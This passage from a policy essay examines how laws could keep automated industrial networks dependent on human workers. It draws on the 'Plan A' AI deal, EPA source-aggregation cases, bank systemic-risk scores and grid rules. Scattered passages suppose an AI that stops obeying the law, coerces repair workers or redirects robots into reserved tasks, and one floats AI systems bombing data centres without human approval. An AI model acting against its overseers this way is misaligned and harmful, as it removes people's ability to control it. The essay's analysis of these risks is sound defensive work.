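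The critical review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* finds a deeper problem in Plan A, which has no procedure for settling such disputes. In one episode, the American president and Xi Jinping bargain, make threats and yell at each other over a dangerous line of AI research. The reviewer replies that international agreements exist to replace such contests with rules, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to do. Governments would be reluctant to put their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing how they would settle disagreements.

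One of the scenario's authors answered that the group had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. He thinks that even an unstructured deal, backed by open research and the threat of destruction, would be a significant improvement on the present. This may be true of AI research, where the two sides could ban one technique without further negotiation. But a cap on robots would have to be renegotiated whenever a new kind of machine appeared, and the reviewer says China already makes more humanoids, industrial robots and machine tools. Chinese negotiators would therefore be giving up an advantage.

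The sympathetic reviewer suggests leaving the robot cap out of the initial deal and adding it a year or two later. In the early years there would be too few robots to rebuild many chip factories if the deal failed, so the cap would add little safety while causing serious diplomatic difficulty. Kokotajlo tells 80,000 Hours that the cap is not one of Plan A's core principles, so the deal could probably start without it.

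That suggestion suits Plan A's aims but is riskier for a legislature that wants to keep people necessary. A fleet that quadrupled each year would be sixteen times as large after two years. If the network became self-sufficient in that time, a cap on further growth would come too late to keep it dependent on people.

### What happens to the robots if the deal collapses?

Plan A proposes that a failed deal should leave the world roughly where it was before. Otherwise the countries would resume their race with far more computing power and might reach superintelligence in weeks. The United States and China could therefore destroy each other's new data centres, an arrangement Plan A calls mutually assured compute destruction. Each country would build its new data centres within the other's reach, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Chips could also stop working unless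 the rival country kept sending them a code.

Davidson explains in his Forethought post why the robots would have to be destroyed along with the data centres and fabs. If a country lost its data centres but kept its fabs, it could soon replace the data centres, and if it lost its fabs but kept billions of robots, the robots could build new fabs. Plan A therefore puts each country's fabs and robots in zones that the other country can easily destroy, either by bombing the robots or by making them destroy themselves. Destruction on that scale would also destroy most of the physical economy.

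Davidson doubts that either government would go through with this. Each would know the other would retaliate, and neither would gain an advantage in the race by losing its own industry. He notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips, and he expects far stronger pressure against destroying most of the economy. One remedy he suggests is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres after a violation without waiting for human approval.

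Kokotajlo sees this loss as part of the design. He told 80,000 Hours that governments should accept it only to stop something worse, and that he does not want them deleting each other's computing power over a trade dispute. But his defence assumes that a country could survive the loss. By the mid-2030s, after years in which few people had worked, robots might be running the farms, water supply and power stations. If nobody could take over these jobs, a government that destroyed its rival's robots and lost its own in return could starve its citizens.

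This is a reason to restrict self-sufficiency before the robots exist. Davidson makes a similar argument about computing power. He leans towards pausing the building of chips and fabs first, because a government can allow more hardware later but would find it very hard to remove hardware that people already value.

### Confining automated industry to zones

Zones would be useful even without a threat to destroy them, because officials could watch what crosses the boundary. In Astral Codex Ten's account of Plan A, all parties to the deal monitor the zones heavily. Plant operators would be responsible for any automated plant outside a zone, and the host government would be accountable to other countries for the whole zone.

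Suppose a zone contains the three plants from the earlier example. While people staff the repair shop, guards at the gate see them arrive every morning. If robots replace them, only raw materials, energy and finished goods cross the boundary. The guards would notice this change, but an inspector at the materials plant would miss it. The guards would also have to check for stored supplies.

However, confinement does not prevent this change and could make it easier, because concentrating plants in a few places may remove much of the work that would have kept people necessary. Lee's doubts about a small workforce depend on industry being scattered. If zones packed the 20,000 sites in the earlier example into 500 large ones, keeping one person on hand at each would take 2,100 workers instead of 84,000.

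If a legislature required every zone to lack at least one essential stage of production and to buy that stage's output from a staffed plant outside, the rule could have the same gap as a rule on single plants. A zone with no chip factory and a zone with no bearing factory could supply each other. Each would comply, but together they might need no people.

### Keeping the stages apart

Another design would let machines run each stage of production but forbid anyone to join the stages into one autonomous chain. A person would have to take part when ore went to the refinery, for example, or when finished parts went to the robot factory. Officials would count how many stages in a row ran without anyone involved, and the firms on both sides of an unstaffed handover would be responsible for it.

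Hazardous materials are a natural place to try this. RAND's scenario of an attack on port fuel tanks shows how much harm machines could do with dangerous substances if nobody intervened. A person who had to approve each transfer of an explosive or a toxic chemical could notice an odd order and refuse it. Requiring this approval would be worthwhile even if the machines could manage without it, because its purpose would be to catch misuse.

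For most goods, such a check would not be worthwhile. RAND thinks that in most settings companies could reduce the risks of robots by properly applying existing good practice for computer-controlled machinery. A ban covering only a few dangerous chains would fit this view much better than one covering all of industry.

The ban would also be a weak way to keep a whole network dependent on people. In the three-plant example, reserving one handover for people would be enough in theory. If only people could carry repaired machines back to the materials plant, that plant would eventually stop without people, and the other two would run out of materials. But robots already carry things between buildings, so a robotic cart could replace the drivers the same day if they refused to work or an AI stopped obeying the law.

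Firms could also weaken the ban legally. A steelworks that takes in ore and sends out finished sheet might count as one stage or five, and a company could put its refinery and its parts factory in one building to avoid a handover. If officials defined stages more finely, firms would have to add people to production lines that have run without interruption for decades.

### Reserving one step for people

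The figures for the three plants suggest a different kind of rule, which would reserve one essential task for people. Repair is the obvious choice in this network because every plant uses it, so even the unstaffed plants depend on the repair workers. A network that delivered a million units of parts a year would need about 100,000 hours of repair work, or roughly 50 full-time workers.

An AI might find fifty repair workers easy to coerce, but the network would need more of them as it grew. If output rose fourfold a year for ten years, as Plan A's cap on robots would allow, it would need more than 50 million. A reserved step would limit growth without permits or an agreed total, because the network could not outgrow the supply of people able to do the work.

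This limit would also give owners a strong reason to look for a way around it. Suppose only people may legally repair machines, so the owners stop repairing them and have robots discard each worn assembly and fit a new one from the parts plant. If three units of parts replace each unit of repair, the network has to produce 2.38 units of parts and 0.95 of materials for each unit of parts it delivers, up from 1.11 and 0.46. It produces roughly twice as much for the same result, but it now uses no human labour.

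The network could keep going like this with up to about 5.3 units of parts in place of each unit of repair. This would still be legal, since no robot would repair anything. The legislature could close this loophole by reserving all work that keeps a machine in service, including replacement. But the owners could then scrap whole machines and build new ones, and the legislature would have to decide whether making a new machine counts as maintaining an old factory.

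A good step to reserve for people would be essential to many plants, have no practical substitute, and need enough people in enough places to make coercion difficult. Its product should also be something owners cannot store for years. Chip manufacture meets the first two conditions fairly well, but chips are small and easy to stockpile. Owners cannot stockpile repairs, though they can store spare machines.

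The law would also have to stop machines from learning the task. If robots in a military depot or a research laboratory could already do repairs, only the law would keep them out of the repair shop, and an AI that had stopped obeying the law could send them in. To make a reserved step effective, a legislature would therefore need limits on individual robots. Those limits might be hard to write, because a robot skilled enough to assemble a pump can probably take one apart.

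Reserving several tasks would help less than it appears to. If each of three tasks had a one-in-three chance of being taken over within a decade, and the chances were independent, the chance of losing all three would be one in 27. But if Cotra is right about general-purpose robots, all three could be taken over together.

### Who answers for a network that nobody owns?

Suppose that the three plants have different owners, who know one another only as customers. The materials plant and the parts plant automated years ago, and the owner of the repair shop now replaces the last workers with robots. That decision makes the network self-sufficient, although the other owners made the same choice earlier and broke no rule. If the repair shop had automated first, one of the other owners would have made the network self-sufficient.

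Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies, and other countries can check what it does. A permit holder would be responsible for a robot and a government for its national total, but nobody would be responsible for what all the robots could do together. Legal tests that group sites under common control would not help here, because no owner controls more than one plant.

Punishing the last firm to automate would be simple but would encourage firms to race to automate first. A legislature could instead require approval before any firm removed the last people from an essential stage. The regulator would have to know which stages were essential and which firms supplied which others. Firms could also challenge a refusal by pointing to a competitor that had received approval earlier.

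A reserved step would be easier to enforce because the duty would not depend on what other firms had done. The repair shop would need a licence showing that people did its work, and the other plants could buy repairs only from licensed shops. Officials could fine a single seller or buyer without first proving that a network existed. They would still need to know about the network when choosing which task to reserve.

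A ban on joining stages would hold pairs of firms responsible. This works when one firm sells directly to another, but much of industry buys through distributors who mix supplies from many sources, so a robot factory might not know whether a person was involved in making a bearing it bought. The law would have to require records to follow each product, or make distributors responsible for goods whose origin they could not show.

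### Lost growth and the power of the state

A separate RAND study suggests how much growth a very broad restriction might prevent. It compares an economy in which AI only assists people with one in which AI can replace them completely. The second grows an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster, which would make it more than 40 per cent larger after a decade. RAND treats these figures as an upper bound because they assume that AI is deployed safely and successfully. A ban on joining a few hazardous stages would reduce growth far less. A reserved step might also reduce growth only slightly at first, but the effect would increase each year as the shortage of workers held back the rest of the network.

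"We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor, arguing that people can enjoy the benefits of growth only if they avoid the risks. Under Plan A's cap, the economy still almost doubles every year. This answers the objection if fast growth would happen anyway. Séb Krier, who once worked for the British government, doubts it would. He thinks Plan A's economic model moves far too quickly from AI that can perform tasks to robots that replace almost all labour, and then to machines that reproduce industry by themselves. If he is right, a cap on robots might not be needed for decades, but governments would already have built the system to enforce it.

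Krier worries more about that machinery. He objects that officials would cap robotics and create "state-administered scarcity rents", meaning income that exists only because the state keeps something scarce. He thinks Plan A's monitoring would catch countries that cheated on the deal but do little to stop governments from abusing their own power.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that the plan would spread power among more companies and countries, and that the public could see how companies train AI. It adds that an American president can already take control of an AI company under the Defense Production Act or cut off its revenue with export controls. This reply is more convincing for AI research than for robots. Public training records would not show whether officials had issued robot permits fairly, and the power to decide each year who may own another robot would be new.

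The money from the permits could also weaken the cap. If the American cap rose from 20 million robots to 80 million in a year, selling the 60 million new permits for $200,000 each would raise $12 trillion, or about $35,000 for every American. Plan A proposes paying such revenue out as a citizens' dividend, which according to Astral Codex Ten grows from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Unless permit prices fell faster than sales rose, a higher cap would mean a larger dividend, so voters who no longer had wages would have good reason to demand a higher cap.

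## What happened when other laws had to choose between the part and the whole?

No law in force appears to restrict industrial self-sufficiency itself, so a legislature would have to learn from laws with other aims. Disputes over what counts as a single polluter under American air pollution law have continued since the 1970s. Bank and electricity regulators faced a problem closer to the one robots pose, because firms that looked harmless individually turned out to endanger a whole system together.

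### One boiler or the whole factory?

In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require permits for new or modified "major stationary sources" of pollution in areas that had not met national air standards. A source was major if it emitted at least 100 tons of a pollutant a year. The law defined a stationary source as any "building, structure, facility, or installation" that emits pollution, so the term could mean a single boiler or an entire refinery.

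Suppose a factory replaces a boiler that emits 150 tons a year with one that emits 120. The new boiler needs a permit if the law treats each boiler as a source, but not if it treats the whole factory as the source, because the factory's emissions have fallen by 30 tons. Lawyers called the whole-factory approach the "bubble", as if a dome covered the site and officials measured only what escaped from it.

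In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a dual definition of a pollution source for areas with dirty air. A company needed a permit if emissions rose significantly from either the whole plant or one of its components, even if cuts elsewhere in the plant offset the component's increase. After a new administration took office in 1981, the EPA switched to the bubble, which counts only the plant's total emissions. It argued that the dual definition discouraged companies from replacing old, dirty equipment, because the replacement would need a permit and the old equipment did not.

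Environmental groups challenged the change, and an appeals court agreed with them. It thought the bubble suited programmes meant to keep clean air clean, but not those meant to improve dirty air. In *Chevron U.S.A. Inc. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the appeals court. The justices found that Congress had not settled the question and that the EPA's answer was a reasonable compromise between economic growth and clean air.

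The larger unit produced the weaker rule in this case. The permit depended on a change in emissions, and within a bubble a fall in one place can offset a rise in another. A robot law could have the same flaw if it counted the people working across a whole site or network. An owner could automate the only repair crew and hire the same number of receptionists without changing the total. A version of the 1980 dual definition would catch this because it would also check each essential task.

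*Chevron* is best known for the broader principle that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that principle in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) but left the ruling on the bubble in place. An American agency enforcing a robot law therefore could not rely on courts to accept its reading of a vague word like "network". Congress would have to define the word or clearly give an agency the power to do so.

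### Three tests for grouping sites

A company may also have several polluting sites. Since 1980 the EPA has treated them as one source only if they are under common control, stand on contiguous or adjacent properties, and belong to the same major industrial group, which officials check with a two-digit code.

The agency considered a test of function, based on whether one activity depended on another. It decided that such a test would be "highly subjective" and require endless detailed analysis, so it chose the industry codes instead. It wanted the result to match what it called a "common sense notion of a plant".

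The industry test alone would break up most self-sufficient networks, because metal mines, steelworks, electronics factories and power stations all have different codes. As an exception, a "support facility" takes the code of the main plant it serves, but in a network where every plant supports the others, officials would struggle to identify the main plant.

### A gas plant and its hundred wells

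Summit Petroleum owned a plant in Rosebush, Michigan, that removed hydrogen sulphide from natural gas. About 100 wells fed it through underground pipes, which Summit also owned. The wells were between 500 feet and eight miles from the plant, spread across about 43 square miles, and Summit did not own the land in between. The plant alone could emit just under 100 tons of pollutants a year. Adding the sulphur dioxide from any one well would take it over the limit above which Summit needed a federal operating permit.

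Everyone agreed that the sites had one owner and belonged to one industry, but they disputed whether the sites were "adjacent". The EPA decided that they were, because the wells, flares and plant worked together to make a single product. It had reasoned this way for decades. It had once grouped a pump station with production operations 21.5 miles away on the other side of a lake, and it had treated two gas terminals 0.9 miles apart as separate because neither depended on the other.

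The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit rejected this reading by two votes to one in *Summit Petroleum Corp. v. United States EPA* (2012). The majority held that "adjacent" describes only where things are, regardless of why they are there. It pointed out that the EPA had rejected a functional test in 1980 and could not bring it back by stretching the meaning of another word. It also held that the agency's long practice of reading the word this way did not make the reading correct. The court sent the case back for the EPA to decide whether the sites were physically close enough to be adjacent.

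Judge Karen Nelson Moore dissented. She thought "close" has no fixed meaning in miles, so the agency could reasonably consider whether two sites formed one operation when deciding whether they were close enough. She also noted that a dedicated pipeline physically joined Summit's sites and that they served no other purpose.

A robot law could avoid the majority's main objection by using a word that refers to function, but the practical objection is harder to avoid. The EPA took nearly five years to classify Summit's sites, with at least 25 conference calls and what the court called "a small mountain of paper". That case was easy compared with a supply network, because it involved one owner, one product and a map of the pipes.

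The American Petroleum Institute, an industry group that supported Summit, also argued that a functional test has no natural stopping point. Pipelines connect nearly every oil and gas site to others, so the agency could keep adding sites across the country, and its decisions would go out of date whenever a producer opened or closed a well. Factories raise the same problem because nearly all of them trade with other factories. A useful functional test would therefore have to be based on whether a group can meet its own needs, as in the Hawkins-Simon arithmetic, and not merely on whether its sites trade with each other.

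### Why the EPA refused to follow the chain

In *Source Determination for Certain Emission Units* (2016), the EPA redefined "adjacent" for oil and gas sites. Sites with the same owner now count as adjacent only if they are within a quarter of a mile of each other and share equipment for processing or storing oil or gas, such as a tank. Two wells that merely feed the same pipeline remain separate.

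The agency also decided that a source could not grow by "daisy chaining", in which each site is close to the next but the ends are far apart. In its example, site A has storage tanks and site B, within a quarter of a mile, sends its waste water to them, so A and B are one source. Site C is close to B but too far from A, so it stays separate even if it also uses A's tanks. A new site D that is close to A and uses its tanks joins A and B, because a source can include several sites around a shared hub.

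This is sensible for air pollution. The EPA thought that chains might run for many miles, cross into the territory of several permitting authorities and add work without making the air cleaner. For a law on self-sufficiency, however, the chain is what matters. A rule that stopped after one link would miss a loop in which a mine supplies a refinery, the refinery supplies a parts factory, and the factory repairs the mine's machines.

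### Suppliers that depend on each other but do not control each other

In the Summit case, one company owned everything. The EPA dealt with separate companies in a 2018 letter about a landfill in Pennsylvania. Keystone, which ran the landfill, planned to pipe its gas to a plant where another company, Meadowbrook, would turn it into fuel. The sites were next to each other and shared an industry code, so whether they counted as one depended on whether they were under common control.

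Until then, the agency had sometimes treated dependence as control, because a firm that supplies another's raw material can influence the other's output. In the letter, the EPA (2018) dropped this approach. Control now means the power to dictate another firm's decisions on matters that affect its air permits, not just to influence them. Even a company that must accept everything another produces is not under the other's control, provided it decides for itself how to run and expand its own plant. The agency advised that the two sites could count as separate, but Pennsylvania had the final decision.

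The agency changed course mainly because the old approach could produce inconsistent and impractical results, though it also thought they could be unfair. If the sites were one source, Keystone's manager would have to certify, at the risk of criminal liability, that Meadowbrook was obeying the law, despite having no access to Meadowbrook's equipment. This is a strong argument against making firms answer for one another, but a weaker one against counting them together. A law can use the whole group to decide who is covered and still hold each firm responsible only for its own conduct.

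The EPA added that companies should not split a source artificially to escape the rules. NACAA, the association of state and local air regulators, still asked in a working draft, *Notes on EPA's NSR and Title V-Related Actions Under Trump Administration* (2018), whether the new test might give companies a reason to arrange their ownership to avoid review.

The agency also narrowed the adjacency test. Under its *"Adjacent" Guidance* (2019), it considers only physical proximity in every industry except oil and gas. States with their own approved programmes keep some discretion, but federal policy now gives very little weight to whether sites work together.

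### Data centres and the power plants beside them

The AI industry is now testing these rules. Many developers want to build gas-fired generators next to their data centres instead of waiting to connect to the public grid. If the data centre and the generators count as one source, their combined emissions are more likely to require a major permit, which takes longer and costs more to get. If different companies own them, they may count as two smaller sources.

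The EPA still recommends the 2018 letter and the 2019 guidance to developers on its page *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*, updated in October 2026. In *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers*, the law firm Gibson Dunn calls the agency's material a "roadmap" that includes ways to keep the emissions of nearby sites from being added together.

In Covington, Georgia, campaigners asked the state not to divide one data centre's 37 diesel backup generators and 33 gas generators between two minor permits. S&P Global reports that the energy company VoltaGrid intends to operate under its own permit, independently of the data centre. North Carolina approved two separate permits for a $10 billion data centre in August 2026, despite the same objection.

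A test based on location can also give a different result from one based on ownership. Duke Energy planned to put 57 temporary diesel generators on Amazon's land in Richmond County, North Carolina. In a draft permit, state officials assigned them to Duke's gas-fired power plant across the road rather than to the data centre where they would stand. Duke told S&P Global that this followed federal guidance, because Amazon has no control over operations that could affect Duke's compliance.

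Opponents have invoked the support-facility exception. In a letter to the EPA, the environmental law group Earthjustice argues that a power plant next to a data centre supports it and so belongs to the same industrial group. That would satisfy one test, but common control is a separate requirement, and the EPA holds that support has no bearing on it.

A federal court may have to choose between the part and the whole in a dispute over data centres in San Antonio, Texas, that have their own off-grid power plants. *Islanded, But Not Unregulated or Unchallenged* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, describes a legal notice that raised the question in July 2026. Three environmental groups sued the developers in September, according to the Environmental Integrity Project's *Environmental Groups Sue Illegal Data Center Power Plant Projects in San Antonio* (2026).

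These disputes concern the simplest kind of network, one customer and one supplier next door. If the law can treat those two as unrelated, it would be unlikely to treat a mine, a chip factory and a repair depot with three owners in three states as a single network.

The comparison has limits because self-sufficiency cannot be added up like tons of pollution, which officials can total and compare with a threshold. Two plants that each make half of what they need may together make everything or still only half, depending on whether they make different things. Distance also matters much less. It is a reasonable test for pollution because sources close together pollute the same air, but a robot can install a bearing made a thousand miles away as easily as one made next door.

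### Why checking each bank was not enough

Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators mostly judged each bank by its own balance sheet. They checked whether it had enough capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, for the risks it was taking.

Supervising each bank separately can miss the risk that one failure will cause others. In a hypothetical ring of ten banks, each has capital of 5 and has lent 6 to the next. If one bank fails and repays nothing, its lender loses 6 and fails too, and so on around the ring. Before the first failure, each bank's supervisor would have seen only a loan to a solvent bank.

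The connections that mattered in 2008 were harder to see and often ran outside banking. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt that September, a money-market fund called the Reserve Primary Fund held $785 million of its debt. The fund could no longer promise investors their full dollar back, and investors began pulling money out of similar funds that had been lending to ordinary companies. In the same week, the US government rescued AIG, an insurer that had sold many banks protection against losses on their investments.

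Regulators responded by measuring how much damage a bank's failure would do to everyone else. In 2011 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published a scoring method that gives equal weight to a bank's size, its connections with other financial firms, how hard its services would be to replace, its complexity and its activity across borders. The method measures connections by what other financial firms owe the bank, what the bank owes them and the securities the bank has issued.

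For each indicator, officials divide the bank's amount by the total for a sample of large banks and multiply by 10,000. A bank with 3 per cent of the sample's lending within the financial system would score 300 on that indicator. Each of the three indicators for connections carries a fifteenth of the total weight, so this would add 20 points to the bank's overall score. A bank that reaches 130 points counts as a global systemically important bank and must hold extra capital, from 1 per cent of its risk-weighted assets in the lowest group to 3.5 per cent in the highest. National supervisors can use their judgement to add a bank that scores less.

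The score measures a bank's place in the network only roughly, because it records how much the bank has lent to other financial firms but not to which ones. The ring of ten banks would therefore get the same scores as a safer pattern with the same totals. If a robot law copied this method, regulators could see which plants supply a great deal, but not whether their customers supply them in return.

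### Did the new bank rules work?

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators across countries, evaluated the reforms in 2021. It found that the largest banks had much more capital and that investors had become less confident that governments would rescue those banks. But many rules changed at once after 2008, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the scores.

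Two bank failures in March 2023 exposed weaknesses in the rules for banks both on and off the list of global systemically important banks. Credit Suisse was on the list and held the extra capital required, yet customers withdrew so much money that the Swiss government arranged its sale to UBS, with public support. Silicon Valley Bank was not on the list, but American officials used an emergency exception for systemic risk to protect all its depositors because they feared runs on other banks.

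Silicon Valley Bank had also benefited when Congress, in 2018, raised the threshold at which banks automatically face stricter federal rules from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. The bank had about $209 billion when it failed.

Several studies found that some large banks also reduce the activities that count towards their scores at the end of the year, when officials measure them, and expand them again in January. In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead. The owner of a robot fleet could likewise reduce its size temporarily if a law counted machines on one known date.

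American attempts to designate other firms one by one went badly. After the crisis, a council of regulators gained the power to designate insurers and other non-bank firms as systemically important, and it designated four. The insurer MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge struck down its designation, partly because the council had not considered how likely MetLife was to get into trouble or what the designation would cost it. The council released GE Capital after it sold much of its business, and it also released the other two, so no such firms were left on its list by the end of 2018.

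A robot regulator would start with much less information than a bank regulator does. Banks need licences and regularly report what they owe and own, while factories do not report who repairs their machines. The two would also have different aims. Bank regulators want the system to survive if one member fails, whereas a law that preserved dependence on people would be meant to make the network stop if people withdrew. Having several firms able to provide each vital service, for example, makes banking safer but would make a robot network harder to stop.

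### Small solar plants and a large blackout risk

Electricity regulators in North America used to focus on big power stations. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability rules for the grid, generally required the owners of solar and wind farms to register only if a site had more than 75 megavolt-amperes of capacity (roughly 75 megawatts) and connected to high-voltage lines. Smaller plants seemed unimportant because the grid could easily replace the output of any one that stopped.

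That reasoning works if small plants fail independently. Solar farms, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, which convert their output into alternating current synchronized with the grid. Software controls how each inverter responds to abnormal voltage or frequency. If many plants use similar settings, one disturbance can make them all cut their output at once.

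In May 2021 a fault at a gas-fired power station near Odessa, Texas, disturbed the voltage for a fraction of a second. Solar and wind farms as far as 200 miles away together cut their output by more than 1,100 megawatts, though the fault had not damaged them. After another fault in June 2022, the grid lost 2,555 megawatts, of which 1,711 came from solar farms. Texas planned its reserves around a sudden loss of 2,750 megawatts, so a slightly larger event could have forced the grid operator to cut off customers.

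Some of the farms that cut their output in the Odessa event were already large enough to be registered, so it is better evidence of a problem with shared settings than of a bad threshold. But it showed that plants over a wide area can fail together for reasons unrelated to their size or owner. A rule that exempted hundreds of small plants would leave the same fault in all of them.

In November 2022 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees NERC, ordered it to register the smaller plants that matter to the grid. The commission approved the new registration criteria in June 2024. They cover inverter-based plants that have, or contribute to, at least 20 megavolt-amperes of capacity and deliver it to a common connection point at 60 kilovolts or more. NERC's deadline for registering them was May 2026. New technical standards are being introduced in stages, and the commission wants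 all of them in force before 2030. One, which it approved in July 2025, requires plants to keep running through brief disturbances.

The words "contribute to" mean that generators feeding the same connection point are counted together. Four solar arrays of 6 megavolt-amperes each would be below the threshold individually, but above it if they shared a connection point. Forming a separate company for each array would not change the result, because the test depends on how the arrays are connected.

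These rules don't cover rooftop solar panels, although a million 5-kilowatt systems would have as much capacity as five large nuclear reactors. Most connect to local distribution lines, which Congress left to the states to regulate.

Electricity regulators could also reduce a system-wide risk by placing a duty on each plant, because the remedy was a better setting in every inverter. A robot law would lack this advantage, since no single setting in a parts factory makes the network around it need people. The nearest equivalent would be a step reserved for people, which would work only at plants that the others could not replace.

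### What would each test do with three separate firms?

Suppose the materials plant, the parts plant and the repair shop from the earlier example belong to three different firms. The sites are 30 miles apart and supply one another, and robots have just replaced the repair workers. The grouping tests give different results.

| Test | Where it comes from | Result for the three plants |
|---|---|---|
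| Power to dictate decisions | Air permits since 2018 | Three separate plants |
| Physical proximity | Air permits since 2019 | Three separate plants |
| Shared connection | Grid registration | One group only if they share the chosen connection |
| Share of the system's dealings | Bank scores | Each plant gets its own score, and the repair shop might stand out |
| Working together | The EPA's approach before *Summit* | Probably one group |

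Only the last test reliably identifies the network, but the EPA found it too subjective in 1980 and the court rejected it in 2012. Applying it everywhere would be unworkable, because twenty thousand sites make about 200 million possible pairs and the EPA took years to reach a decision on one company's wells. A regulator could instead start from a short list of essential sites, such as fabs and large repair depots, and trace only their suppliers and customers.

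The bank scores suggest a way to make this fair. A bank's surcharge depends on its connections with others, but the bank answers only for its own capital. Under a robot law, regulators could likewise look at the whole network to decide that the repair shop is essential, then require only that shop to keep people in certain jobs. This would avoid one of the EPA's worries about Keystone and Meadowbrook, because the materials plant would not have to certify anything about its neighbour.

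Lawmakers would also have to choose between a fixed threshold and designation. With a threshold, owners know in advance whether they are covered, but some businesses will stay just below it to avoid the rules, and size may be the wrong thing to measure. The repair shop in the earlier example had about 50 workers and might be the smallest of the three plants, yet the other two could not run without it. A regulator could designate the repair shop, but the MetLife case suggests that the owner would sue and that the regulator would need evidence about both the danger and the cost. The Basel method combines the two approaches by using a published score to identify most cases and leaving room for judgement about the rest. It seems more promising than either approach alone, if officials can get the data.

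Splitting a network into separate firms would be the obvious way to avoid a rule based on ownership. If the law applied to any owner of more than 10,000 robots, a company with 40,000 could divide them among five subsidiaries. Regulators could deal with this fairly easily by counting everything under the same parent. They would find it much harder to deal with a company that sold its repair division to an independent firm and signed a long contract with it. Companies often do this for ordinary reasons, so it would be difficult to prove that the purpose was to avoid the law.

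American banking law gives a partial answer. When the Federal Reserve decides whether one company controls another, it considers the business they do together as well as the shares one holds in the other. But its presumptions about business dealings apply only when one company holds at least 5 per cent of the other's voting shares, so two firms with no shares in each other could depend on each other completely without triggering them.

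A grouping test is harder to evade if it depends on something expensive to change. Lawyers can create a new company in a day, but a solar developer who wants a separate grid connection has to pay for another line and another transformer. A robot law could group all the plants that rely on the same repair depot or the same source of chips, whoever owns them. To escape the grouping, the owners would have to build a second depot with its own robots, tools and spare parts. Some would do so if the rule cost them enough. The network would then be harder to stop, because it would have two depots.

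## What if the network is spread over several countries?

Suppose country A makes chips, country B makes motors and magnets, and country C mines ore and assembles robots. Each government tests its own industry by asking whether it could keep running if foreign trade stopped. A has no motors, B has no chips and C has neither, so all three correctly conclude that their industries depend on other countries. But this test doesn't show whether the industries depend on people. If C's robots dig the ore, run A's fabs and wind B's motors, the network formed by the three countries may be able to run without people.

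A country can depend on foreigners without depending on human labour, and vice versa. For example, an economy that imported nothing and had a hundred million people working in its mines and factories would need no foreigners, but it would stop without its workers.

A national test reveals little about how much human labour a robot takes. Suppose each robot needs one set of chips and one set of motors, and making each set wears out a tenth of a robot. A's chip factories and C's assembly halls have no workers, but workers in B spend 20 hours on each set of motors. Each robot assembled in C then takes 25 hours of human labour, 20 for its own motors and 5 for the motors of the robots worn out in making it. If B automates its motor factories, the figure falls to zero in all three countries, but customs officers in A and C would see the same goods crossing the border as before.

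People keep some control when robot factories in one country depend on supplies from another. Officials in country A can stop assembly in country C by refusing to let chips leave, even if no person works in A's fabs. But this works only while the machines obey the officials, because a robot could still load the chips after an official has refused the export licence.

### Where the parts of a robot come from

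The real supply chain looks somewhat like the example. VerWey (2026) concludes in *Physical AI*, a primer from the American research centre CSET, that no country has every stage of robot production. The table draws on VerWey for reducers, on MERICS's *Embodied AI* for computers, screws and humanoids, and on McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* for magnets and motors.

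| Part | Main suppliers |
|---|---|
| On-board AI computers and training software | Nvidia (United States), which most large Chinese robot makers use |
| Strain-wave reducers | Harmonic Drive Systems (Japan), about 80% of the market |
| Ball screws for precise positioning | Schaeffler (Germany), THK and NSK (Japan), 90% between them |
| Rare-earth magnets | China, about 69% of mining and 90% of refining and magnet processing |
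| Electric motors | Many firms that also supply makers of cars and appliances |
| Finished humanoids | China, about 90% of output in 2025 |

These shares are rough. MERICS counts 12,800 Chinese humanoids in 2025, which would be 80 per cent, not 90, of Epoch AI's world estimate. VerWey complains that the industry lacks good data on production and demand, so a few trade bodies and banks shape the prevailing view of it.

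It is also unclear what makes a supplier Chinese or German. VerWey repeats an estimate that four firms hold 75 per cent of the world market for industrial robots: ABB of Switzerland, FANUC and Yaskawa of Japan, and KUKA of Germany. But according to MERICS, factories in China install more robots than the rest of the world combined, and Chinese companies supplied over 57 per cent of the Chinese market in 2024. This would give Chinese companies at least 28 per cent of world sales and leave less than 75 per cent for everyone else. The estimate may be old, or KUKA, a German company with a Chinese owner, may be counted in both figures. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a supplier's nationality depends on where its owner is or where its factory is. Nvidia is also hard to classify, because it designs its chips in California but has most of them made in Taiwan, on Dutch lithography machines.

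Motors matter less than the example of A, B and C suggests. McKinsey rates them a low risk for shortages because many factories already make them. It rates the magnets inside them a high risk, along with strain-wave reducers and planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a strong push or pull. A government that wanted influence over robot production would therefore get more of it from magnets than from motors.

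### Would self-reliance bring the whole chain home?

The United States and China both want to depend less on each other for robots. On 28 October 2026 President Trump signed a proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (White House, 2026), after a Commerce Department investigation found that these imports threaten national security. The proclamation sets no tariffs yet (Stan, 2026, *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says*). American officials must first negotiate with trading partners of their choice and report back within 180 days. Trump may then impose tariffs, quotas or fees, or set up a programme to encourage investment in American production.

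Moving production home would take much more than assembly plants. *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?* (Sun, 2026) reports that the United States imported $5.8 billion of the $11.4 billion of machine tools it bought in 2025, and that it tends to import the precise ones. Sun found no confirmed American volume producer of the grinders that finish small gears. A new American reducer factory would probably have to start with foreign grinders and rely on foreign spare parts for them.

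American strategists don't generally want to make everything at home. The *Memorandum for President Trump on a National Robotics Strategy*, from the Washington policy group SCSP, calls for independence from China but recommends economic agreements with Japan, South Korea and the European Union, especially Germany. If that strategy worked, the supply chain would still cross several borders.

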